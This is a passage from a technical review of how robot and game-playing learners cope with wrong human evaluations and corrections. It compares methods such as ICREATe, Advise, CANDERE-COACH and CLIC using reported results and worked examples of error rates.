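| ICREATe, silence ignored | Corrections | 129.3 | −8,609 | 12.45 | 84.9 |
| ICREATe | Corrections | 188.65 | −6,623 | 16.4 | 99.5 |
| ICREATe | Both | 193 | −9,308 | 4.9 | 57.7 |
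| ICREATe, conflict queries answered without error | Corrections | 196.5 | −5,417 | 15.2 | 114.2 |
| ICREATe, conflict queries answered without error | Both | 199.5 | −6,179 | 7.6 | 69.1 |

The best CartPole result, 199.5, comes from a teacher who answers every query about conflicting feedback correctly. Celemin and Kober included this version because people may concentrate harder when a robot asks them something. They admit that people could still be confused, and treat the versions with and without errors as rough bounds on what a real teacher would achieve. But answering these queries perfectly brings the teacher's overall error rate below 40%, so comparing 199.5 with HG-DAgger's 107.6 isn't fair.

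In the fair comparison, where learners receive only corrections and 40% of these are wrong whether or not the learner asked for them, ICREATe beats HG-DAgger in all four games. The version of HG-DAgger in this test already alerted the teacher to unfamiliar states, so ICREATe adds the conflict queries and the rule about silence. In CartPole, the conflict queries raised the return from 107.6 to 129.3, and the rule about silence raised it by another 59 points. That rule also accounted for about two thirds of the gain in Skiing and nearly three quarters in Enduro. Asking again accounted for most of the improvement only in Pong.

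It is hard to say why silence helped so much. A real teacher who stays silent has often seen nothing wrong. But the simulated teacher gave its unprompted feedback at random moments, and the paper does not explain when the teacher left queries unanswered. If that was random too, its silence contained no information about the learner's actions, and the gain would have come from self-approval, which protected majorities that were already right.

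ICREATe lost most of its advantage when half the feedback was evaluations. It scored about the same as HG-DAgger in Pong and well below it in Enduro. In CartPole the mixture made little difference, as one would expect with only two actions. Queries also helped a learner that received only evaluations. Celemin and Kober added both kinds of query to Deep TAMER, and its CartPole return rose from 24.4 to 98.15 even though 40% of the answers were wrong.

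CEILing came last in every game. Even with three times as much feedback, it reached only 19.7 in CartPole and −13.25 in Pong. Celemin and Kober conclude that it is very sensitive to mistaken feedback, but missing feedback could also explain the results. CEILing treats uncorrected steps as good, and this teacher commented on only a random share of steps. If the tested version kept that rule, it treated most of the learner's mistakes as good because the teacher hadn't commented on them. A run with error-free feedback would have separated the two explanations, but all the simulated tests included errors.

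The paper reports a single return for each setting and the approximate number of episodes needed to reach it, but not the number of runs or the spread between them. In Pong, with corrections only, ICREATe scored 16.4 when 40% of the answers to its conflict queries were wrong and 15.2 when all of them were right. Wrong answers are unlikely to have helped, so chance probably moves these scores by a point or more. The difference between 4.9 and 4.8 in Pong is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between 188.65 and 107.6 in CartPole is probably real.

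### What a second answer can settle

Celemin and Kober argue that asking again should work even if the teacher is no more careful the second time. If 40% of the feedback is wrong, they reason, 40% of the states may contain contradictory feedback, while the other 60% have correct labels. The learner asks again in the contradictory 40%, and the teacher answers correctly in 60% of those. That shifts 24% of all states towards the right action and leaves 16% wrong.

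The flaw is that a wrong label creates no conflict by itself. If it is the only label in its state, the policy simply fits it. Suppose instead that every state has two possible actions and two labels. Both labels are right in 36% of states, both are wrong in 16%, and they disagree in 48%. The learner asks for a third label only where they disagree, and that label is right 60% of the time, which settles another 28.8% of states correctly. The final majority is therefore right in 64.8% of states, well short of the 84% that follows from the argument.

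A majority vote among three labels in every state would also give exactly 64.8%, because a third label cannot change the majority when the first two agree. Conflict queries therefore achieve the same accuracy with an average of 2.48 labels per state instead of 3.

The learner saves even more labels if it keeps asking until one action leads by a set number of votes. With two actions and a teacher who is wrong 40% of the time, a learner that stops at a lead of eight votes picks the right action about 96% of the time, after 37 labels on average. A majority vote over a fixed number of labels would need about 75 to reach the same accuracy.

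ICREATe doesn't quite do this, because A(s) estimates the share of labels that clash with the policy and ignores the size of the majority's lead. With a 40% error rate, that share settles near 40% however many labels arrive. It is the same in a state with three labels against two as in one with 60 against 40, although the majority in the second is almost certainly right. If the threshold is below 40%, the learner keeps asking in both states, and if it is above 40%, it asks in neither. Celemin and Kober report, however, that in CartPole the share of states with high aleatoric uncertainty first rose and later fell. Where the rule was on, silent approvals may partly explain the fall, since each one agrees with the policy and so lowers the share of clashes.

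Conflicts between labels reveal more of the teacher's mistakes when there are more actions to choose from. With six actions and errors spread evenly, two labels match but are wrong in only 3.2% of states. Two matching labels are then right 92% of the time, compared with 69% when there are only two actions.

None of this works for systematic errors, because the wrong labels are consistent and the policy fits them perfectly. A(s) then falls to zero, so the learner never asks the teacher about the part of the task where it most needs correction.

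Asking again can even do harm, as with the teacher from the previous section who is wrong 10% of the time in half of the states and 70% of the time in the other half. With two actions and two labels per state, the labels conflict in 18% of the states this teacher understands and 42% of those the teacher misunderstands, so 70% of the queries fall in the second group. Across all queries, the teacher's answers are right only 48% of the time, compared with 60% for the teacher's feedback in general. After the third label, the majority is right in 59.4% of states, slightly fewer than the 60% with a single label. The simulated teacher in Celemin and Kober's test made each error independently, so their results do not cover this case.

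Conflicting labels may also both be right. Nguyen and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, give the example of two teachers who prefer different actions in a situation where either would work. A learner that imitates both will appear highly uncertain, and if it asks whenever it is uncertain, it may never stop asking. They suggest that epistemic uncertainty is a more reliable signal because it generally falls as data accumulate, however much the teachers vary. Their own method asks only where the learner predicts that it will fail to make progress towards its goal. In two navigation tasks, this greatly reduced the number of queries without worsening performance. However, the teacher must also report the distance to the goal with each answer and at the end of each attempt.

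A persistent error is easier to find with a second source to check against. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) combines an expert with a rule of thumb that is easy to query but often wrong. A classifier learns to predict when the two would disagree. The learner uses the rule's label when the classifier predicts agreement and asks the expert otherwise. The classifier can learn that the rule always fails in a certain kind of state, which repeated questions to the rule would never reveal. But the method assumes the expert's answers are correct, so it doesn't protect against the expert's misconceptions.

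### What theory guarantees

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved how well a learner can do by choosing when to query a noisy expert. They assume that each answer is a fresh random draw from a probability distribution that depends only on the state and the time step, and that the learner starts with a class of models, one of which describes this distribution exactly. The margin of a state is the probability of the expert's most likely answer minus that of the second most likely.

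Their algorithm keeps track of all the models that still fit the answers so far. In each state it measures Δ, the largest difference between its current model's prediction and that of any other model that still fits. It then asks the expert only if

margin ≤ 2γΔ

where the margin is the one its current model predicts and γ is a constant that depends on how the models turn scores into probabilities. As answers accumulate, Δ shrinks. The learner therefore stops asking in a state where the expert splits 60 to 40 once it has enough data to be sure which side is ahead. This is the distinction that ICREATe's A(s) cannot make.

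The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the learner loses, over all its attempts, compared with a target policy that always takes the expert's most likely answer. In the simplest case there are N possible models for each time step and the target policy never enters a state with a margin below ε. For tasks of H steps, the regret is then at most of the order of

H²·log N / ε²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The bound hardly grows with the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The bound on the number of queries has an extra factor, the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting states whose answers it could not have predicted from earlier ones.

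At a 40% error rate, the margin is 0.2 with two actions and 0.52 with six if the errors are spread evenly across the five wrong actions. The bound scales with the inverse square of the margin, so it is nearly seven times larger with two actions than with six.

Usefully, the only margins that matter to the result are those in states the target policy visits. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a driver who is confident on familiar roads but may not know what to do in an emergency. A DAgger-style analysis would need the driver to be confident wherever the learner might end up, including in emergencies the learner causes.

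Asking again doesn't correct a mistake the teacher makes most of the time, because the target policy is defined by the expert's most likely answers. Sekhari and colleagues note that this policy may not be the best one for the task. If the teacher chooses the wrong one of two actions 70% of the time in some kind of state, the wrong action becomes the target in the theorem. The margin between the two actions is then 0.4, twice the margin for a teacher who is wrong 40% of the time, so the learner needs fewer answers to settle on the wrong action than it would need to learn the right one from the second teacher.

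Their experiment was a much easier test than Celemin and Kober's. It also used CartPole, but the single expert acted perfectly while the cart was in the region where a good policy keeps it, and at random only outside that region. The learner made far fewer queries than DAgger, though it took longer to reach the best score. The exact algorithm is practical only for simple classes of models, such as linear ones, so the experiment used an approximation and a network with four hidden neurons. The guarantees for sequences of decisions also apply only to corrections. For feedback that shows only whether the learner's action matched the expert's, Sekhari and colleagues proved bounds for single decisions and left sequences as an open problem.

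Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption that the learner's class contains the expert's policy. Their guarantee is weaker and resembles the one Ross and colleagues gave for DAgger. The extra cost it allows depends on how far the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert's answers, and more training does not reduce that disagreement. If 40% of the answers are random errors, no policy can agree with more than 60% of them, so the disagreement is at least 0.4. For a task of 100 steps in which one wrong action adds at most 1 to the cost, the bound then allows 40 units of extra cost.

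Both lines of work have the learner collect answers in the states it reaches itself, which matters a great deal when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some tasks, the number of demonstrations needed by any method that learns only from recorded noisy demonstrations grows as 2ᴴ, because an error in a demonstration changes everything that follows. An expert who is right at each step with probability 0.6 completes 20 steps without a mistake about once in 27,000 attempts. A learner that asks about its own states has a 60% chance of getting the right answer at every step, whatever happened before.

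*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a more general model of noise, in which the expert follows the right policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. If the learner knows η and the noise distribution, the number of recorded demonstrations it needs can grow with task length H as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, but the number of rounds of questions grows only as H². At a 40% error rate, lengthening a task from 20 steps to 30 multiplies (1 − η)⁻ᴴ by about 165 and H² by 2.25. The result shows the value of asking in the right places, but the learner asks about every state it visits, so the method does not reduce the number of questions within a run.

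The idea was tested on small language models that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The teacher, another language model, had a 20% chance of making an error at each step, and after its first error everything it wrote was random. One group of learners always took their own most probable next step and asked the teacher about the states they reached. These learners achieved perfect accuracy. Learners trained on the teacher's recorded runs learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Learners that asked the teacher but chose their own steps by random sampling also learned nothing.

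Real teachers do not come with a known error rate, and without one the right action may be impossible to identify. If a teacher says "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time, then either left is correct and the teacher errs 30% of the time, or right is correct and the teacher errs 70% of the time. The answers look the same in both cases, and more of them will not help. Sriraman and colleagues get around this by assuming that there is one right action in every state and that

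α·(1 + ρ) < 1

where α is an upper limit on the error rate and ρ is the largest share of the errors that can fall on any single action. This guarantees that the right action is more common than any wrong one in every state. Independent errors at a rate of 40% satisfy the condition even if they all fall on the same action, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A teacher who is always wrong about one kind of state does not satisfy it, however reliable that teacher is everywhere else.

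## Filtering and discounting wrong evaluations

Asking the teacher again takes up their time. A learner can also reduce the effect of wrong evaluations it has already received, by giving evaluations less weight when the teacher is unreliable or by trying to identify the wrong ones.

### Weighing evaluations by the teacher's reliability

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise, which keeps a score d for every action in every state. The score is the number of times the teacher has approved of the action minus the number of times the teacher has disapproved of it. Advise also needs the teacher's consistency C, the probability that an evaluation is correct, which is 1 minus the error rate. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

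Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Suppose the error rate is 40%, so C is 0.6, and an action has three net approvals. The formula gives 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77. If the learner wrongly assumes C is 0.9, the same three approvals give 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001), which is above 0.99.

If C is the probability that an evaluation is correct, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by it. That factor is 1.5 when C is 0.6 and 9 when C is 0.9. When C is 0.5, the factor is 1 and feedback has no effect. When C is below 0.5, approval counts against an action.

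In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one right action, so approval of one action also counts against the others. With six actions and a C of 0.6, three net approvals raise an action's probability from 17% to only 40% and lower those of the other five to 12% each.

Advise is for learners that also receive a reward from the task itself, such as points in a game. It multiplies each action's probability of being right based on the feedback by its probability based on the rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, with two actions, the rewards so far might give the approved one only a 20% chance of being right. With three net approvals and a C of 0.6, the combined probability is 46%, so the learner still slightly prefers the other action. With a C of 0.9, it is 99.5%, and the rewards hardly matter. TAMER can't weigh feedback against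 the task's reward because it replaces that reward with predicted approval, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a scripted teacher on very small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher evaluated every action and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. When 45% of the evaluations were wrong, it scored 0.21 and 0.16. Three methods that turn feedback into rewards or values scored between 0.01 and 0.16. However, Advise was given the true error rate, whereas the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have helped those methods.

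### When the learner misjudges the teacher

A real teacher's C is unknown, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. The teacher commented on half of the steps and was right 80% of the time. When the learner assumed a C of 0.55, it learned little faster than it would have without a teacher. When it assumed that the teacher was always right, it learned faster than with the true value. The teacher gave so much feedback in this test that wrong evaluations probably didn't outnumber right ones for long. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

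Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, found more serious harm to performance when they fixed C at 0.8 for teachers whose true consistency was different. Their method instead estimates C during training by comparing the teacher's evaluations with what the rewards indicate about each action. With this method, in a small Pac-Man game, a teacher who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. The method needs the rewards because the error rate can't be estimated from feedback alone (see the previous section).

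Even a correct C is an average over the whole task, and Scherf, Turan and Koert point out in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that such a value can't account for errors confined to certain states. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time overall but always approves of the wrong action in one kind of state. With C correctly set to 0.6, ten such approvals give the wrong action a probability of 98%, because the formula counts each repetition as new evidence. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz use the task's rewards to decide where to invert feedback, an approach discussed in a later section.

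In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. They still set C to 0.7 for everyone, and asked 26 people to evaluate recorded Pac-Man games. On one board, the learner averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a scripted teacher and 462 with the human evaluations. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

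The scripted teacher did worse because it knew only one way to win and systematically disapproved of good moves that belonged to others.

### Deep COACH on a limited budget

Advise needs a separate count for every state, which is impractical for a robot that rarely sees the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore replaced the counts with a neural network that treats the correct evaluation as a hidden variable. Deep COACH also uses a neural network, but it has neither an estimate of the teacher's reliability nor a reward from the task. It adjusts the policy in proportion to

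f · ∇ log π(a|s)

where f is the evaluation, 1 or −1, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. If each evaluation flips with probability η, its average value is (1 − 2η) times the correct one. At a 40% error rate, the average update therefore points in the right direction but is only a fifth of its proper size.

That fits what Li and colleagues found when they tested Deep COACH in their CANDERE-COACH paper. They used Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task from the previous section), Lunar Lander, where the learner lands a spacecraft, and Door Key, where it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A scripted teacher approved an action only if a trained expert policy would have chosen it. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH still learned Cart Pole when 40% of the feedback was wrong, though slowly.

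With feedback limited to 1,000 evaluations, the learner performed much worse, and its performance even declined as training went on. After reaching the limit, the learner keeps training on the same stored evaluations, with no new ones to offset the errors. In Door Key at the same error rate, the return reached about 0.4 with unlimited feedback and about 0.2 with limited feedback.

Li and colleagues gave each task just enough evaluations to solve it when all the evaluations were correct. In Cart Pole, 1,000 were enough and 750 were not. By the measure used earlier, 1,000 binary labels with a 40% error rate carry about as much information as 29 correct ones, so Deep COACH's failure isn't surprising.

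### How CANDERE-COACH filters evaluations

CANDERE-COACH adds a second neural network to Deep COACH. This classifier predicts whether a reliable teacher would approve of a given action in a given state. It learns from a small set of correct labels before the agent's training begins.

During training, the software stores the teacher's evaluations and repeatedly draws a random batch of them. For each evaluation in the batch, it calculates the classifier's loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the teacher's evaluation. An evaluation with a high loss is suspicious. For example, if the classifier predicts approval with 90% probability, an approval has a loss of 0.11 and a disapproval 2.3.

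The software sorts each batch of evaluations by loss and keeps those with the lowest losses, up to the assumed share of correct feedback. It treats the others as suspicious. It flips some of them, because the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no answer must be right, and ignores the rest. According to Li's master's thesis on the method, *CANOR COACH* (2024), it flips 60% of the suspicious evaluations. At a 40% error rate, it therefore keeps about 154 evaluations from a batch of 256, flips about 61 and ignores about 41.

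Both the policy and the classifier then train on this cleaned batch. The classifier needs retraining because the learner keeps reaching new states as it improves. In Cart Pole with 30% noise, the share of correct evaluations that got through a fixed classifier fell over time. With retraining, the share rose to about 95%, even though the classifier had started with only 25 clean examples. With 40% noise, the share fell and then fluctuated instead. Retraining is risky because the classifier learns from labels it selected. If its early predictions are wrong, it may keep the evaluations that match them and flip the correct ones.

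A simpler rule is to keep only the evaluations that match the classifier's prediction. Li tried this and it didn't work as well, because a classifier trained on so few examples predicts poorly. The classifier's losses can still rank evaluations usefully when many of its predictions are wrong.

### What the filter achieved

Li and colleagues compared CANDERE-COACH with two versions of Deep COACH that received the same amount of clean feedback. One version started with the same clean examples in its memory. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

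In Cart Pole, CANDERE-COACH learned well at a 30% error rate. At 40% it still learned, though unstably, while Deep COACH failed. In Door Key, it beat both baselines at either error rate. In Lunar Lander, a landing counts as successful only if the return is above 200. At 30%, CANDERE-COACH did well while both baselines stayed below that threshold. At 40%, it had the highest return but also stayed below the threshold, so the claim that the method copes with 40% noise doesn't hold for the hardest task.

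The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes. Each number is how many clean examples a version used when it beat the baselines, and "no" means that it didn't beat them with the number tested (12 in Door Key and 150 in Lunar Lander).

| Task and error rate | Fixed classifier | With retraining | With retraining and flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
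| Door Key, 30% | no | 12 | 12 |
| Door Key, 40% | no | no | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | no | no | 150 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | no | no | 150 |

Flipping made the difference in the harder cases. Without it, retraining in Lunar Lander left the learner worse off than plain Deep COACH.

Lunar Lander has four actions, which makes approvals particularly unreliable early on. A learner that acts at random chooses the expert's action a quarter of the time. At a 40% error rate, 15% of all its actions then receive a correct approval and 30% receive a false one, so two thirds of approvals are wrong. Later, when 90% of the learner's actions are right, six out of seven disapprovals are wrong at the same error rate, so a learner without a filter is punished mostly for good actions.

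Li and colleagues also added the filter to Deep TAMER and called the result CANDERE-TAMER. In Cart Pole, it learned successfully at a 30% error rate, while Deep TAMER did poorly. At 40%, it still did better than Deep TAMER but much worse than at 30%.

### Where the clean examples come from

To produce the clean examples, the software gets the best action in each of a number of states from an expert policy. It labels that action as approved and all the others as disapproved, so 150 states in Lunar Lander yield 600 labels. Because these labels identify the best action, they are absolute corrections, although the method is meant for teachers who can judge actions without knowing the best one.

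In Cart Pole, 25 correct actions carry nearly as much information as all 1,000 evaluations at a 40% error rate. The baselines had clean examples too, so the filter makes better use of them. But Li and colleagues did not compare the filter with a policy trained on the clean examples alone, which would have shown how much the noisy feedback added.

They also tested CANDERE-COACH with errors in the pretraining data. In Cart Pole, it still beat Deep COACH at error rates of 10% and 20%, though it did worse than with clean pretraining data. At 30% its performance degraded, and Li reports in the thesis that it no longer beat Deep COACH. Without flipping, it had no advantage even at the lower rates. The results at 40% therefore depend on a source of correct labels.

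### Knowing the error rate

CANDERE-COACH also needs the teacher's error rate as an input, because that rate determines how many evaluations it keeps. Suppose the rate is set to 40% but the teacher is wrong only 10% of the time. CANDERE-COACH then flips 24% of each batch. At most 10% of the batch can be errors, so it turns at least 14% of the batch from right to wrong. Even with a perfect classifier, at least 17% of the evaluations used for training are wrong, compared with 10% without the filter.

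Li proposes estimating the error rate from contradictions. The software groups similar states and looks for groups in which the teacher both approved and disapproved of the same action, or approved of two different actions. With 5,000 evaluations in Cart Pole, it estimated 38% when the true rate was 40%, and 14% when the true rate was 10%. With 500 evaluations, it estimated only 28% when the true rate was 40%. A filter set to 28% would leave at least 13% of its training labels wrong, even with a perfect classifier. So a reliable estimate needs several times the 1,000 evaluations that the Cart Pole learner received. Systematic errors would also make the estimate too low, because they rarely produce contradictions.

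*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the exact error rate with an upper limit on the total number of wrong labels. An adversary sees each correct label and decides whether to flip it, so the errors no longer have to be random. The learner still has to know the limit.

### False approval and false disapproval

Li and colleagues assume symmetric noise, meaning that a false approval is as likely as a false disapproval. Many teachers probably make one of these errors more often than the other. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give more praise than punishment and tend to stop praising once the learner seems to have mastered the task.

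If both rates are known, a learner can correct for them without deciding which evaluations are wrong. Let a be the share of good actions that the teacher disapproves of and b the share of bad actions that the teacher approves of. Replacing each evaluation f with

(f + a − b) / (1 − a − b)

makes its average equal to the correct value. For a lenient teacher with a = 10% and b = 50%, an approval becomes 1.5 and a disapproval −3.5. Disapproval counts for more because this teacher rarely disapproves without reason. If a and b are both 40%, the correction just multiplies every evaluation by 5. That restores the average size of the updates but also magnifies the random errors, so it doesn't solve the problem of a small budget.

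*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer, using a vision model to judge whether the agent has completed its task. It corrects the policy updates for the judge's false positives and false negatives instead of filtering the judgements.

The two rates may also change during training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this problem in language models that reason in steps. Steps are often labeled by whether the model then reaches the right answer. A wrong step therefore gets approval if the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets disapproval if the model later makes a mistake. Both error rates depend on how good the model is at the time.

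Human evaluations can also change with the learner's behaviour, as in the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. This conflicts with another assumption of CANDERE-COACH, that each action in each state has only one correct evaluation. If a teacher sincerely gives opposite evaluations of the same action in the same state, a classifier whose only inputs are the state and the action would treat one of them as an error.

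### Errors that look plausible

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests a filter called RIME on teacher errors that depend on the situation. The teacher compares two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed RIME for such comparisons. Like CANDERE-COACH, it keeps labels that agree with its current predictions and flips some that strongly disagree.

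A scripted teacher gave wrong answers 10% to 40% of the time in three simulated walking and running tasks. The errors fell at random ("uniform"), on pairs of similar clips ("similar"), on pairs that the learned reward model rated almost equally ("uncertain"), or on pairs chosen for both reasons ("both"). The table shows the final returns, averaged over five runs, at a 30% error rate.

| Errors | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
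|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Uncertain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Returns often varied by more than 100 between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. But in HalfCheetah, errors in uncertain cases reduced the return by more than half compared with the same number of random errors, and at a 40% error rate the learner barely moved. In 94% of cases across all error types and rates tested in that task, RIME failed to come first against three methods that don't filter. The figures for Walker and Quadruped were 63% and 56%.

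Filters that sort by loss can miss errors in difficult states, where the classifier is unsure. If CANDERE-COACH's classifier gives approval a probability of 55%, a correct approval has a loss of 0.60 and a false disapproval a loss of 0.80. Both would fall in the middle of the batch, among many other evaluations. Random errors are easier to catch because many of them occur in states where the classifier is confident. Li and colleagues tested CANDERE-COACH only with random errors, but real mistakes may well cluster in the difficult states.

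Errors in difficult cases can also do little harm, as the Walker results suggest, because it matters little which of two nearly equal clips the teacher prefers. Li, Kethireddy and Das also used a small vision-language model as the teacher in Cart Pole, and it got 45.8% of its comparisons wrong. The learner reached a return of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but the learner did worse with it than with random errors (−158 against −22). That comparison rests on a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

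The harm done by a wrong evaluation of a single action should also depend on the action. If a teacher wrongly disapproves of a nearly optimal action, the learner loses little by avoiding it. Wrongly disapproving of the only safe action does far more harm, but both mistakes count equally towards the error rate.

Some newer methods let the error rate vary from one example to the next. *CleanRM* (2026) learns from a few clean judgements and many noisy ones, as CANDERE-COACH does, but doesn't assume that every judgement is equally likely to be wrong. It applies to judgements of language models' answers. People easily agree on whether an answer failed to follow an instruction, but agree much less on whether it should be more practical or more sympathetic.

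*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a rating when three simulated annotators disagree about it. One annotator is always slightly fooled by deceptive states, and another rates them erratically. If all three were fooled to the same degree, they would no longer disagree, and the learner would lose this reason for caution.

In *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026), the learner reduces its trust in misleading rewards without discarding them. During a long period of corrupted rewards, its trust settled at a low, steady level, then recovered once the rewards became reliable again. A learner that permanently deleted the suspicious data could not have reconsidered it.

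## Treating a correction as a range of acceptable actions

A learner can repair a wrong evaluation by flipping it, but it can't repair a wrong correction to a robot's movement this way because the correction has no single opposite. Discarding every inexact correction would leave the learner with almost no data.

The learner can instead draw a weaker conclusion from each correction. If the teacher changes the steering from −0.3 to 0.05, 0.05 is probably not exactly right, but the right value is probably closer to 0.05 than to −0.3. Zhaoting Li and colleagues based CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections) on this idea. They introduced it in *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (2025), which later became *From Action Labels to Sets*. CLIC turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from that set.

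### How flexible policies copy small errors

Averaging the labels cancels small random errors, but it fails when two different routes would both work. Many robots therefore use more flexible policies, which can represent both routes.

One such policy is an energy-based model, a network that gives every possible action a score, called its energy, and selects actions with low energy. Implicit BC, an energy-based form of behavioural cloning, trains the network to give the teacher's action a lower energy than other actions drawn at random. If the teacher's action is slightly off, the right action can be among those others, and training then raises the right action's energy. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action in many small steps. It learns to do this by removing noise added to the teacher's actions, so it learns to reproduce those actions along with any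 errors in them.

Suppose a robot has 16 corrections for the same situation, each with a typical random error of 0.2. Their average is typically off by 0.05. A policy that reproduces the spread of the corrections is typically off by 0.2 every time it acts, and more corrections don't help, because the policy only learns the spread more accurately. With very few corrections, a flexible model can put a separate probability peak on each one.

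### Relative corrections that go out of date

A stored relative correction can pull the policy back after it has improved. In the earlier steering example, a nudge from −0.3 to −0.1 became misleading once the policy had reached the right value of 0.1.

D-COACH stores only recent labels to limit the damage from contradictions. López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, points out that a network trained only on recent data tends to forget what it learned before. Keeping labels longer would reduce forgetting but leave more contradictory labels in the data, so D-COACH struggles with tasks that need a lot of data.

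Her alternative, BD-COACH, stores the robot's action and the direction of the correction instead of a finished label. A second network learns from these records to predict which way the teacher would correct a given action in a given state. When the software returns to an old state, it computes the current policy's action there and applies the predicted correction to it.

López Bosque compared the two methods on three simulated tasks for a robot arm: sliding a puck, opening a drawer and pressing a button. At first the learner received the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. Varying the memory size from 3,000 to 30,000 corrections then made little difference, even to D-COACH. The learner next received absolute positions, which make the tasks harder and require more feedback. D-COACH's success fell by about 20% in all three tasks, while BD-COACH's fell by only about 5% in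 the puck and drawer tasks. Old corrections therefore seem to do serious harm mainly when a task requires a lot of feedback.

The simulated teacher in these tests always had access to the best action. If a teacher sometimes gave corrections in the wrong direction, the second network would learn from those too.

### From a correction to a set

CLIC deals with old corrections without a model of the teacher. It keeps both the robot's action, a⁻, and the teacher's action, a⁺. For a relative correction, a⁺ is the robot's action plus a step in the direction the teacher indicated. In the simplest version, an action a is acceptable if it is closer to the teacher's action than to the robot's:

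‖a − a⁺‖ < ‖a − a⁻‖

where ‖ ‖ means distance. The acceptable actions fill half of the space of all actions, on the teacher's side of a boundary midway between a⁻ and a⁺. In the steering example, the boundary between −0.3 and −0.1 is at −0.2, so every value above −0.2 is acceptable. That was true when the teacher gave the correction and it's still true when the policy has reached 0.1. The old correction no longer pulls the policy anywhere, because 0.1 is already in the set.

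Combining the half-spaces from several corrections can locate an action that none of the corrections specified on its own. Suppose a robot moves in a plane, its x and y velocities can each range from −1 to 1, and the right action is (0.3, 0.3). The teacher can only nudge the robot by 0.4 left, right, up or down. After each correction, the robot tries the centre of the remaining acceptable region.

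| Robot's action | Teacher's action | Acceptable actions | Share of all actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | x above 0.2 | 40% |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | y above 0.2 | 16% |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.2) | y below 0.4 | 4% |
| (0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | x below 0.4 | 1% |

The remaining actions form a small square centred on the correct action, (0.3, 0.3). A policy that copied any of the teacher's four actions would be off by between 0.1 and 0.32, and one that copied their average, (0.45, 0.225), would be off by 0.17.

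The example works because every half-space contains the right action. A half-space contains the right action exactly when the label improves on the robot's action, so a correction that goes too far in the right direction produces a half-space that excludes it.

A half-space is a cautious reading of a correction, and it rules out little. If the teacher's sense of direction is fairly good, CLIC can narrow the set to a cone that opens from the robot's action towards the teacher's:

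angle between (a − a⁻) and (a⁺ − a⁻) ≤ α/2

Here α is the full opening angle of the cone. If the teacher's direction can be off by up to 45°, α must be at least 90°, or the right action may fall outside the cone. In *Beyond Behavior Cloning*, the success rate fell when α was less than twice the angle of the teacher's error.

For absolute corrections, where the teacher shows the whole action, the set can be a ball around the teacher's action:

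‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ r·‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

with r below 1, so that the robot's own action stays outside. A large correction then gets a large ball and a small correction a small one. This suits teachers whose errors grow with the size of the correction, like the simulated teacher in CLIC's tests.

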